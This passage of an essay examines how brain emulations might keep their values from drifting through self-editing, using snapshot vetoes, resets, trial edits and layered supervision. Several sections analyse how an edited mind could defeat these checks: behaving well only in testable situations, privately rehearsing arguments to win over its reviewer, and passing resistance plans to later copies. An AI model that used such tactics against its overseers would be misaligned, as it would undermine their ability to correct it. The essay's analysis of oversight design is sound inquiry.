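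Penalties are vulnerable in the same way. Gandhi's friend can deter him only while he cares about his possessions, and an emulation that stopped minding poverty would no longer fear a fine. A lock that blocked forbidden edits would not depend on what the emulation cared about, and another copy could hold the key. But a lock may have a drawback. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, people who behave well under outside control learn little about their own willpower, so they may trust themselves less once the control ends. An emulation whose lock failed after 50 years would have no record of resisting temptation.

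A rigid rule also prevents good changes, though a rule about edits prevents fewer of them than a rule about values would. The young man became an abolitionist by reading, arguing and making a friend, and a ban on self-editing would not have stopped him. But the ban would stop an emulation from removing a violent temper that years of effort had failed to control. It could also preserve a mistake in the original scan. If the copying process had dulled the emulation's sympathy for other people, a strict ban would keep it dulled, and the emulation might not care enough to ask for an exception.

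## Giving an earlier copy a veto

An emulation could store a snapshot of itself and later run it to judge each edit after seeing the effects. With a fixed rule, the emulation would have to decide which edits are acceptable before anyone has seen what they do. People have no comparable way to consult the person they were ten years ago.

Before its first edit, the emulation stores a snapshot of itself where later versions can't alter or delete it. It also saves its state just before each edit. After a trial period, someone the emulation trusts runs a copy of the first snapshot and shows the copy what the edited version has done and the reasons it gives. If the copy objects, software resets the emulation to its state just before the edit. Each review uses a new copy of the first snapshot, so earlier reviews don't affect the copy's judgment. The edited version must not be able to block the reset,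 because it may prefer to stay as it is.

Nobody has tried giving an earlier copy a veto, so the case for it rests on argument. The nearest evidence about letting an earlier self overrule a later one comes from psychiatry.

### Which earlier version to ask

Suppose the veto holder accepts values up to 5 points away from its own, as Gandhi would. If each version's immediate predecessor holds the veto, it doesn't prevent a slide, because an edit of 1 point is within the limit and 100 of them take the emulation from 100 to 0. If the version from ten edits back holds it, values can move by only 5 points in any ten edits, but that still allows 50 points in 100 edits. If the original holds it, the emulation's values stay within 5 points of the original's, however many edits it makes.

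The table gives the largest drift each arrangement allows, on a 100-point scale. The original holds the veto until there are enough earlier versions to choose from.

| Who holds the veto | After 20 edits | After 100 edits | After 200 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The immediate predecessor | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| The version ten edits back | 10 | 50 | 100 |
| The version fifty edits back | 5 | 10 | 20 |
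| The original | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In the formula for Gandhi's stopping point, 5 / (1 − *r*), a stored snapshot makes *r* equal to 0, because its standard stays fixed as the emulation's values drift. The stopping point is then 5. The snapshot's mistakes don't build up either. If it misjudges the distance by 2 points, the emulation might drift by 7, but the next comparison is still with the snapshot's unchanged values.

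The original can review edits in groups. At $40,000 an hour for computing, a two-hour review after each of 100 edits would cost $8 million, while one after every ten edits would cost $800,000. The emulation could go past the limit between reviews, but software could then undo the whole group of edits.

Changes in a real character are harder to limit than changes in a single number. If the original tolerates a change of up to 5 points in each of 20 concerns, a version that has changed by 5 points in all 20 might still seem like a stranger.

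### Judges who know less

Forethought's report on lock-in describes the most detailed published scheme of this kind. An institution stores its goals as one or more minds, which could be emulations of particular people, and runs fresh copies of them to judge each hard case. The fresh copies haven't had years of work in which their values could drift. But they may have to learn a great deal about the case, and somebody then has to tell whether this has changed their values or only helped them apply those values.

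Forethought describes three signs that a better-informed version has drifted:

- Its wishes contradict the original's values, which the original stated so clearly that any sensible listener would notice.
- A short but faithful summary of its wishes convinces a less-informed version that it has broken a rule they never wanted broken.
- Its verdict depends on something that it agrees shouldn't matter, such as the order in which it heard the arguments.

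Less-informed versions can look for the first two signs by questioning better-informed ones at length. Limited AI systems could help by searching for accurate summaries that would make a less-informed version object. The institution wakes many copies of the original for each important decision and briefs them differently to detect the effects of order. The copies can compare conclusions and suggest how to brief further copies. Forethought expects this to remove much of the arbitrariness, though perhaps not all.

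An emulation could use the same method on an edit that made it more productive. Three copies of its snapshot might hear first that the edited emulation gets more work done, and three others might hear first that it has stopped calling its brother. If the first three approve and the others object, the verdict depends on the order in which the copies heard the facts.

When such disagreements persist, Forethought's institution can choose an option that is imperfect but not disastrous, and keep its minds away from the argument that caused the disagreement. An emulation could likewise refuse the edit. But Forethought acknowledges that these methods also suppress changes that come from honest reflection. It wanted to find out whether anyone, including unscrupulous people, could make an institution's values last, so the scheme is better at preventing change than at allowing good changes.

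Readers of Armstrong's story about his seven stages suggested simpler checks. One proposed simulating an argument between the first Armstrong and the seventh. If the seventh couldn't convince the first, the change would stop at the last stage whose values the first found convincing.

Another reader suggested allowing at most two or three steps between a person and the version whose values count. This limits drift only if each step is also limited in size. Three steps of 5 points each allow 15 points of drift, but a single step of unlimited size could reach the bottom of the slope. The reader would also have let the later version change the number of steps. That would bring back the slippery slope, because a Gandhi three steps down would decide whether to allow three more.

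### What could mislead the snapshot

An original may not understand a successor that has made itself much smarter. Forethought's tests mostly assume that the mind being tested is no more capable than its testers, so they can spot anything that would reveal to it that it is being tested. To build stronger minds, the institution could make each one only slightly more capable than its testers and give the testers more computing power. But the gap between an original and its fiftieth successor could be much larger.

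The original could still judge its successor's conduct, which is easier to follow than its reasons. It can see that its successor has abandoned its brother without understanding a 400-page argument. But an edit can change values before it changes conduct, so the original would also want to test copies of its successor in invented situations, such as an emergency in which helping a friend would cost a month's income. A clever successor that wanted to keep its new values could behave well in all of these tests. Forethought points out that a mind could save its bad behaviour for situations too long or difficult to simulate.

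The successor might also manipulate the snapshot. A critic of the simulated argument asked whether it would count if the seventh Armstrong won by hypnosis, since he might consider hypnosis a decent and efficient way to communicate with lesser minds. The proposer then ruled out any method that the other side would regard as brainwashing if it knew all the facts. But someone would have to decide which facts were morally relevant, and that was a large part of the original problem. Another suggestion was to let the two exchange only written if-then statements with probabilities attached. Its proposer wasn't sure that this would exclude brainwashing, or that many racists would give up racism after such an exchange.

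An edited emulation remembers being the snapshot, and if it had access to the snapshot file, it could practise persuading it. Suppose it prepares 100 different defences of an edit, each with a 3% chance of winning the snapshot over. If it tries them all in private, there is about a 95% chance that at least one will work. If the simulation always gives the same result from the same state and inputs, a defence that works once will work every time. So the edited version should have no access to the file, and somebody else should write the briefing.

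Asking several copies helps less than it seems to, because copies of one mind share its weak points. An argument that fools one of them will probably fool the rest. If their mistakes were independent, a bad argument with a 20% chance of fooling each of five copies would fool all five in only about one review in 3,000. Briefing the copies differently would make their mistakes somewhat more independent.

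Even an honest briefing changes the snapshot that reads it. If a snapshot needed a day's reading for every year it had missed, then after two centuries it would need more than six months of study, and by the end it would no longer be quite the person who was stored. These changes don't accumulate, because each review starts with a fresh copy, but the briefings get longer.

An unedited copy that lived alongside the edited one wouldn't need such a briefing, because it would know the same world. It could also still learn from books, arguments and friends. Its values would drift as people's ordinarily do, so it couldn't guarantee the 5-point limit, and running it would double the emulation's costs. Still, it might be the better judge of an edit made a century after the scan.

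A snapshot can also understand everything and still be wrong. The young slaveholder would veto the abolitionist he became. One of Armstrong's readers accepted this kind of result, thinking that a racist with all the facts he considered relevant might remain a racist. Like a ban on self-editing, a veto that covers only edits would still let someone change his mind through experience, but it could preserve a defect from the scan, because the snapshot would have the same defect and might object to the repair.

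### The Russian nobleman

A well-informed snapshot would still need some right to overrule a later self who disagrees with it. Parfit (1984) imagined a young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman who expects to inherit vast estates. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife agrees to revoke it. He makes her promise to refuse even if he asks her himself, as he does in middle age, and tells her to regard the man who asks as someone else.

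Parfit notes that people of sound judgement can normally release others from promises made to them. If a general orders an attack at dawn, tells his troops to ignore any later order and then orders a retreat, the troops should retreat. The middle-aged nobleman is sane, so his wife can think herself still bound only if she believes that, in some sense, he isn't the man she promised. Parfit finds this belief plausible, because she loved the young man and the loss of his ideals may seem to her like his death.

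Parfit (1973) first told the story in *Later selves and moral principles*, where the young man calls the older one just his "later self". In the 1984 version he calls him his "corrupted later self", which makes the wife's choice look easier than it is. If the young man had instead made her promise never to let the peasants have the land, and had grown generous with age, few people would admire her for refusing him.

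Another difficulty is that if the older man is someone else, the young man was giving away another person's land. Parfit gives some weight to the objection that people can commit only their present selves. He also says that talk of successive selves suits sudden changes but can't describe gradual ones. An emulation that moves 1 point at a time never reaches a moment when one self ends and another begins. The original's claim on it could only weaken gradually, and would be strongest for the early edits, which the original would have the least reason to object to.

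Bagchi (2025), in *Contract and the Problem of Fickle People*, raises a related doubt about long-term commitments in general. People keep revising their values, so a binding promise puts their older values ahead of their newer ones. Bagchi considers this fickleness a valuable moral feature.

The nobleman's wife has to guess what his younger self would say if he knew how things had turned out. An emulation's friends could instead wake the snapshot and ask it, and it might release them from the promise.

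### Instructions written before an illness

Some people with severe mental illness already give an earlier self a say over a later one. In a psychiatric advance directive, they write down while well how they want doctors to treat them in a crisis. In a self-binding directive, they also consent in advance to treatment they expect to refuse. Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, compared Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, and found that only Dutch law explicitly provides for them. Getting legal authority to act on one there can take more than four weeks, by which time the crisis may already have caused harm.

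The largest recent evidence on ordinary directives comes from Tinland, Loubière and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission*. They randomly assigned 394 French patients to usual care or to an offer to write a directive with help from someone who had experienced mental illness. Over the next year, 27.0% of those offered help had a compulsory hospital admission, compared with 39.9% of the others. The groups didn't differ significantly in how many people were admitted at all, so some patients may have gone in willingly instead.

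Only 54.6% of the patients who got the offer completed a directive, and 29 of them used it in a crisis. Yet 26 fewer people in that group had a compulsory admission. If the written instructions alone had caused the difference, almost every directive that patients used would have had to prevent an admission. Some of the benefit probably came from writing the directive or talking to the helper.

Other evidence is mixed. *Advance directives in patients with schizophrenia* cites two meta-analyses in which directives and similar plans reduced compulsory admissions by 25% and 23%. But *Effect of Crisis Plans on Admissions and Emergency Visits* notes that a study at several centres failed to repeat one of the early successes. *Implementing Advance Choice Documents as Part of Routine Mental Health Care* (Namasaba, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) describes a London mental health trust where patients had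 made 77 such documents but doubted that staff would find and honour them in a crisis.

Many patients want their earlier decisions to bind them. In *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021) analysed the reasons given by 565 people with the condition. Self-binding directives were favoured by 82%, most of whom said that illness distorts their thinking. Another 12% were against, and two fifths of those said that their thinking when unwell was valid. Only a small, self-selected share of the charity members invited took part, so the percentages may not hold for patients in general.

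The usual justification for a Ulysses contract is that a patient with bipolar disorder typically recovers and can then say whether the doctors were right to overrule them. An emulation can't rely on this, because after editing it may be lucid and capable and never return to its old view. Psychiatry has a version of this problem too. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* observes that such contracts often aim to bind people who will probably still be legally competent.

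Brain implants are a closer comparison. In *Consent in flux*, Zhao and Lin (2026) discuss people who agree before a trial that surgeons will remove the device at the end, but come to experience it as part of themselves. One woman, known as Patient R, had an implant that warned her of epileptic seizures, and she said she lost a part of herself when it was removed against her wishes. Zhao and Lin argue that the earlier consent shouldn't automatically override a competent person who has changed her mind after living with the device.

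By analogy, a competent emulation that liked its edit would have a serious claim to keep it. The claim is weaker if the edit itself made the emulation like it, but Zhao and Lin rightly say that a change in preferences doesn't by itself prove a loss of autonomy. They also treat leaving the trial and losing the implant as separate, so a person could leave and keep the implant. A snapshot's veto could similarly stop further edits but leave the last one in place. This would still prevent long-term drift in values, without erasing a competent mind's recent life.

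### Margo and the blissful emulation

In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed extremely happy. He asked readers to suppose that, before her illness, she had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening disease. Dworkin argued that her earlier decision should keep its authority. He reasoned that people care about what makes their lives good as a whole as well as about enjoying them, and that Margo's earlier opinions about what made her life good still stood because she could no longer form new ones.

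The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied in 1995 that people who sign such documents know little about what life with dementia will be like, and can't revise their choice once they find out. She thought doctors should give more weight to the interests of the patient in front of them.

Most edited emulations, unlike Margo, could still form opinions about their lives as a whole, so Dworkin's reasoning would favour their latest competent decision over the snapshot's. An emulation that has fixed all its rewards at the maximum and no longer cares about anything else is much more like Margo, and Dworkin's argument would support letting the original undo that edit. Dresser could answer that the original had never felt such bliss and was in no position to reject it. But that objection seems weaker here, because the original could try the edit in a copy, reverse it, and ask the copy what it was like.

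### What the woken copy is owed

If emulations have experiences, the copy that judges an edit is a person too. It wakes remembering that it consented only a moment ago, but it did so before learning that 200 years had passed or that its wife was dead. Forethought says some of its methods would raise severe ethical problems if anyone used them on human minds, but it sets those problems aside.

Somebody also has to decide what happens to the copy after its verdict. Since the snapshot remains, deleting the copy after a two-hour review might seem no worse than making someone forget an afternoon. The comparison is less convincing after six months of study, when the copy may have made friends and plans. Storing every copy would avoid deletion. Five copies for each of 100 reviews would make 500, which would cost $30 million to $50 million a month to store as full snapshots. Storing only their differences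 from the original should cost far less.

The earlier copy's future should not depend on its verdict. If objecting would bring the original back to life, the copy has a selfish reason to object. If it will be deleted after giving its verdict, it has a reason to prolong the review.

A copy might also find the experience so distressing that it asks never to be woken again. Someone else would have to record the request, because the next copy would start from the same file and not remember making it.

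## Resets, trial edits and limits on what may be edited

Regular resets remove every change to an emulation, whether or not anyone has noticed a problem, whereas a veto removes an edit only if an earlier copy objects to it. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, described groups of related emulations whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. The group first tests one emulation's loyalties thoroughly and saves its state. Each copy then works for a short time, consents to deletion, and is replaced by another copy of the same saved state, so no copy runs long enough for its values to drift far.

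Unlike most safeguards, resetting emulations to a saved state might make money. A group could save an emulation at its most alert and use a new copy for every short task, so that no worker was tired or bored. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour.

Hanson expects that using copies made for a single day's work would cut costs by a factor of two or three, but the copies would lose the chance to learn from their tasks. In *Shulman On Superorgs* (2011), his reply to Shulman, he added that copies that adapt to different jobs may be impossible to merge into one mind. A group that kept to a single version would therefore innovate much less, and the version that was best on average might be much worse at each job than a specialist.

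One online proposal would run an emulation of an ethical scientist very fast and reset it after every subjective hour, letting each copy pass on only a virtual book to the next. A commenter pointed out that each copy would have more to read than the last. If every hour's work added one minute of reading, the 61st copy would spend its whole hour reading. The book could also carry drift from one copy to the next. A copy that had come to resent the resets could write down a plan for ending them, and the plan would survive the next reset.

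Resets also erase an emulation's useful self-edits along with the harmful ones, so anyone who wants to keep an improvement has to update the saved state. Shulman expected groups to do this, and imagined them testing teaching methods and simulated drugs or surgery on huge numbers of copies, then building the next generation's template from the best performers. Values would hold steady within each generation but could still drift from one template to the next.

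Whether routine deletion is wrong depends partly on what matters in survival. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* quotes Hanson as saying bluntly, "When life is cheap, death can be cheap as well." Hanson expects emulations to think of a short-lived copy's end as something they chose not to remember, and Shulman thinks someone who cares about psychological continuity, as Parfit did, might agree. Shulman also imagines a soldier who would die for her country a hundred million times, provided other copies could take up her life's projects.

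But the group would choose an emulation because it accepted deletion, and Shulman suggests using psychological methods to strengthen that attitude. Consent that somebody has selected and trained for is weak evidence that deletion does no harm. A copy might also change its mind before it was due to be deleted. Shorter intervals make each deletion a smaller loss, but hourly resets would delete 8,766 copies per year of running time.

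### Trying an edit on a copy

An emulation that wanted to keep its improvements could try each one on a copy. The edited copy would run for a long simulated period beside an unedited one, and software would discard the edit unless somebody confirmed it by a deadline. A reader of Yudkowsky's post about dangerous offers compared this with changing the screen resolution in Windows XP. Windows restores the old setting after a few seconds unless the user confirms the new one, in case the new setting leaves the user unable to see the screen.

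The timer works because a bad setting prevents the user from confirming it. An edit that wrecked an emulation's reasoning might lapse in the same way. But an edit that wrecked its values could leave it eager to confirm the edit, so the unedited emulation, or someone else, has to decide whether to keep it.

Even then, a trial detects sudden harm much better than slow drift. Suppose testers can score an emulation's concern for its friends on a 100-point scale. Each copy's score typically varies by 2 points because the copies have had different experiences. The testers reject an edit if the edited copy scores at least 5.7 points lower than the unedited one, which is twice the typical random difference between them. An edit that lowers the score by 10 points at once will usually fail on the first day, but one that lowers it by half a point a year will easily pass a one-year trial and lower the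 score by 25 points over 50 years.

Adding copies to both groups averages out random differences and shortens the trial, but increases the total running time across all copies. The costs below assume $40,000 per copy per hour.

| Copies in each group | Years until the fading shows | Total years of running time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.3 | 23 | $8 billion |
| 4 | 5.7 | 45 | $16 billion |
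| 25 | 2.3 | 113 | $40 billion |

A trial can rule out only changes large enough to detect before it ends. The error and the rate of fading are invented, and computing may become far cheaper, but this limit would remain. The testers would also have to know which concerns to measure.

Edits can also interact. Yudkowsky has argued that each part of the brain evolved to work with the other parts as they are, so a fifth change is more likely to break something than the first. He also argued that some kinds of madness might take a while to appear. One reader thought the brain could adapt to moderate changes if they came slowly enough. If Yudkowsky is right, each trial should use a brain that already contains all the earlier edits. Even then, a delayed effect of the first edit might appear during the trial of the tenth, and the testers could blame the wrong edit.

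### Barring the dangerous edits

Trials would matter less if an emulation could rule out the edits most likely to change its values. A ban on editing valuation circuitry is meant to do this, but it assumes that valuation is separate enough from the rest of thought for such a ban to work. In his reply to Shulman, Hanson suspected that Shulman pictured a mind's values as a small file that any number of copies could share. Hanson thought it far from obvious that values in a large mind can be separated so easily from everything else.

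Research on stimulants supports his doubt. People take these drugs to concentrate, which sounds like an edit to ability and not to motivation. *Stimulant medications affect arousal and reward, not attention networks* (Kay, Wheelock and colleagues, 2025) used brain scans to compare how closely activity in different regions rose and fell together in 337 children who had taken a prescription stimulant that morning and more than 5,400 who hadn't. The groups differed in networks involved in movement and wakefulness, and in networks important for learning from reward. They did not differ significantly in the attention networks, although the study had a 95% chance of detecting a difference there. Five healthy adults showed the same main changes after taking methylphenidate (Ritalin).

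Kay and colleagues also cite research in which people who already performed well did no better on stimulants, and sometimes did worse, but believed they had improved. An emulation judging its own edits could make the same mistake.

Other research links mental ability to willingness to make an effort. *Striatal dopamine can enhance both fast working memory, and slow reinforcement learning* (2025) found that methylphenidate made people less sensitive to the mental effort they had made to earn rewards. *Neurochemical drivers of effort*, a review, reports that dopamine medication makes Parkinson's patients less inclined to avoid demanding mental tasks, even when nobody offers a reward. An emulation that raised its dopamine to improve its memory might therefore also find hard work less burdensome, and start putting work ahead of its friends without intending to.

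Reward signals also reach far beyond any short list of circuits. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) reports recordings from more than 620,000 neurons in 139 mice that turned a wheel to earn water. Neurons across essentially the whole brain responded to the reward, while signals about a picture shown on a screen appeared in fewer regions. But a neuron that responds when a thirsty mouse drinks doesn't necessarily affect how much the mouse values water.

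A clean separation therefore looks unlikely, though a partial one may be possible. Berridge found that wanting and liking depend on partly different systems. Drugs also can't target one region as a self-edit could, which may explain some of the overlap. A short list of forbidden circuits would miss many edits that affect motivation, but extending it to cover every response to reward would forbid almost every edit.

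Capping the number or size of edits avoids the need for a list of what may be edited. An annual cap would only slow the drift, since an emulation that lost 2 points a year would lose all 100 in 50 years. A lifetime cap of 20 edits, each causing a loss of at most 1 point, would limit the direct loss to 20 points. But an inspector can measure only how much an edit changes the brain, which is a poor guide to how much it changes a person's values. Turning up a circuit by 2% slightly alters many connections but may have little effect on values, while changing the learning rules alters no connections at first but could affect values much more.

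Hanson assumes that nobody will understand early emulations well enough to make more than a limited set of tweaks. But he also imagines a time when 1,000 useful tweaks are available, which would be enough for a very long chain of edits.

### Gaining ability without editing

The strictest limit is to leave the brain unedited and become more capable by running faster, making copies or using outside tools. This prevents all drift from self-editing, but ordinary drift continues, and running faster fits more of it into each calendar year. At the 260 times human speed that Hanson imagined, if a human friend took ten seconds to answer a question, the emulation would experience a wait of 43 minutes. It would probably talk mostly to other fast emulations instead of the people who knew it before.

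Running for longer would also change an emulation. Extrapolating from human ageing, Hanson expects older emulations to prefer peace to excitement, to lie less, and to be less neurotic and more trusting. Many people would welcome those changes. But this is a forecast, since nobody has observed a human mind much older than 120.

Using copies can reduce this ageing. Ten copies working for a year use as much computing as one copy working for ten years, and each is only a year older at the end. But they can't combine their memories, so they have to explain their findings to one another. Using copies therefore suits ten separate experiments better than a single theory that takes a decade to work out.

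Outside tools are easier to take away than a module wired into the brain, and they can change the emulation only through what it sees, hears and learns. They still carry a risk, because an emulation that let a tool make most of its decisions could keep its values but rarely act on them. For an emulation with enough computing power, though, using outside tools looks safer than editing, because nobody has to know where values are in the brain.

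### Layers of supervision

Forethought combines several of these safeguards in its plan for an institution that wants its values to last. Workers with short tasks often return to a well-tested state. Workers who need years of experience can't return that often, so less experienced minds supervise them. The supervisors may not understand every decision, but they can block anything catastrophic. For example, a researcher might think about a problem for months while copies that have spent much less time on it approve each new idea.

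Several workers can also do the same task separately and adopt the majority's answer. If each of five workers had an independent 10% chance of having drifted, the chance that most of them had drifted would be less than 1%. But copies of one mind tend to drift together, so their chances would not be independent.

Whatever corrupted the worker could also corrupt its supervisors. Forethought suggests letting them see only parts of the worker's mind that would reveal a change of goals but not the reasons for it. If a few supervisors remain unaffected, they can raise the alarm and have both the worker and the other supervisors reset.

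Forethought thinks it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate almost all the internal drift it wanted to. But it mainly means newly designed AI, which engineers could build to be easy to inspect. Nobody can read goals in a human brain, so supervisors of an emulation would have to rely much more on its behaviour. A worker with three full-time supervisors would also cost four times as much to run as one with none.

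### When the safeguards work

Methods that keep good values fixed would work just as well on bad ones. Shulman points out that a government could staff its army and police with billions of copies of one loyal emulation, replacing each before it could have doubts. One copy could be assigned to watch each of the other residents. Such a force could protect a liberal constitution or maintain "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism".

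Past regimes have changed partly because their leaders died. Forethought cites the economist Bryan Caplan's view that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. It also cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing, so death may matter less than Caplan thinks. A regime run by regularly reset emulations could prevent both the deaths of its leaders and changes in their views.

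Keeping values fixed might also mean giving up inquiry. Values that would not survive scrutiny can last if nobody is allowed to examine them, and Forethought notes that a sufficiently cautious institution could stop philosophy altogether. It might also halt technological progress to prevent new situations that raise questions its founders hadn't answered. An institution that did this too early might never be able to leave the Earth, in which case it would last no longer than the planet.

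Forethought suggests that some stability may be needed to stop others from locking in worse values. It also suggests that an institution could resist every source of change except a few it endorses, such as voting or moral reflection. For a single emulation, the nearest equivalent is a rule that restricts only self-edits. Frequent resets are much stricter. If someone had reset the young slaveholder every night for 15 years, he would have begun each morning with the same opinions.
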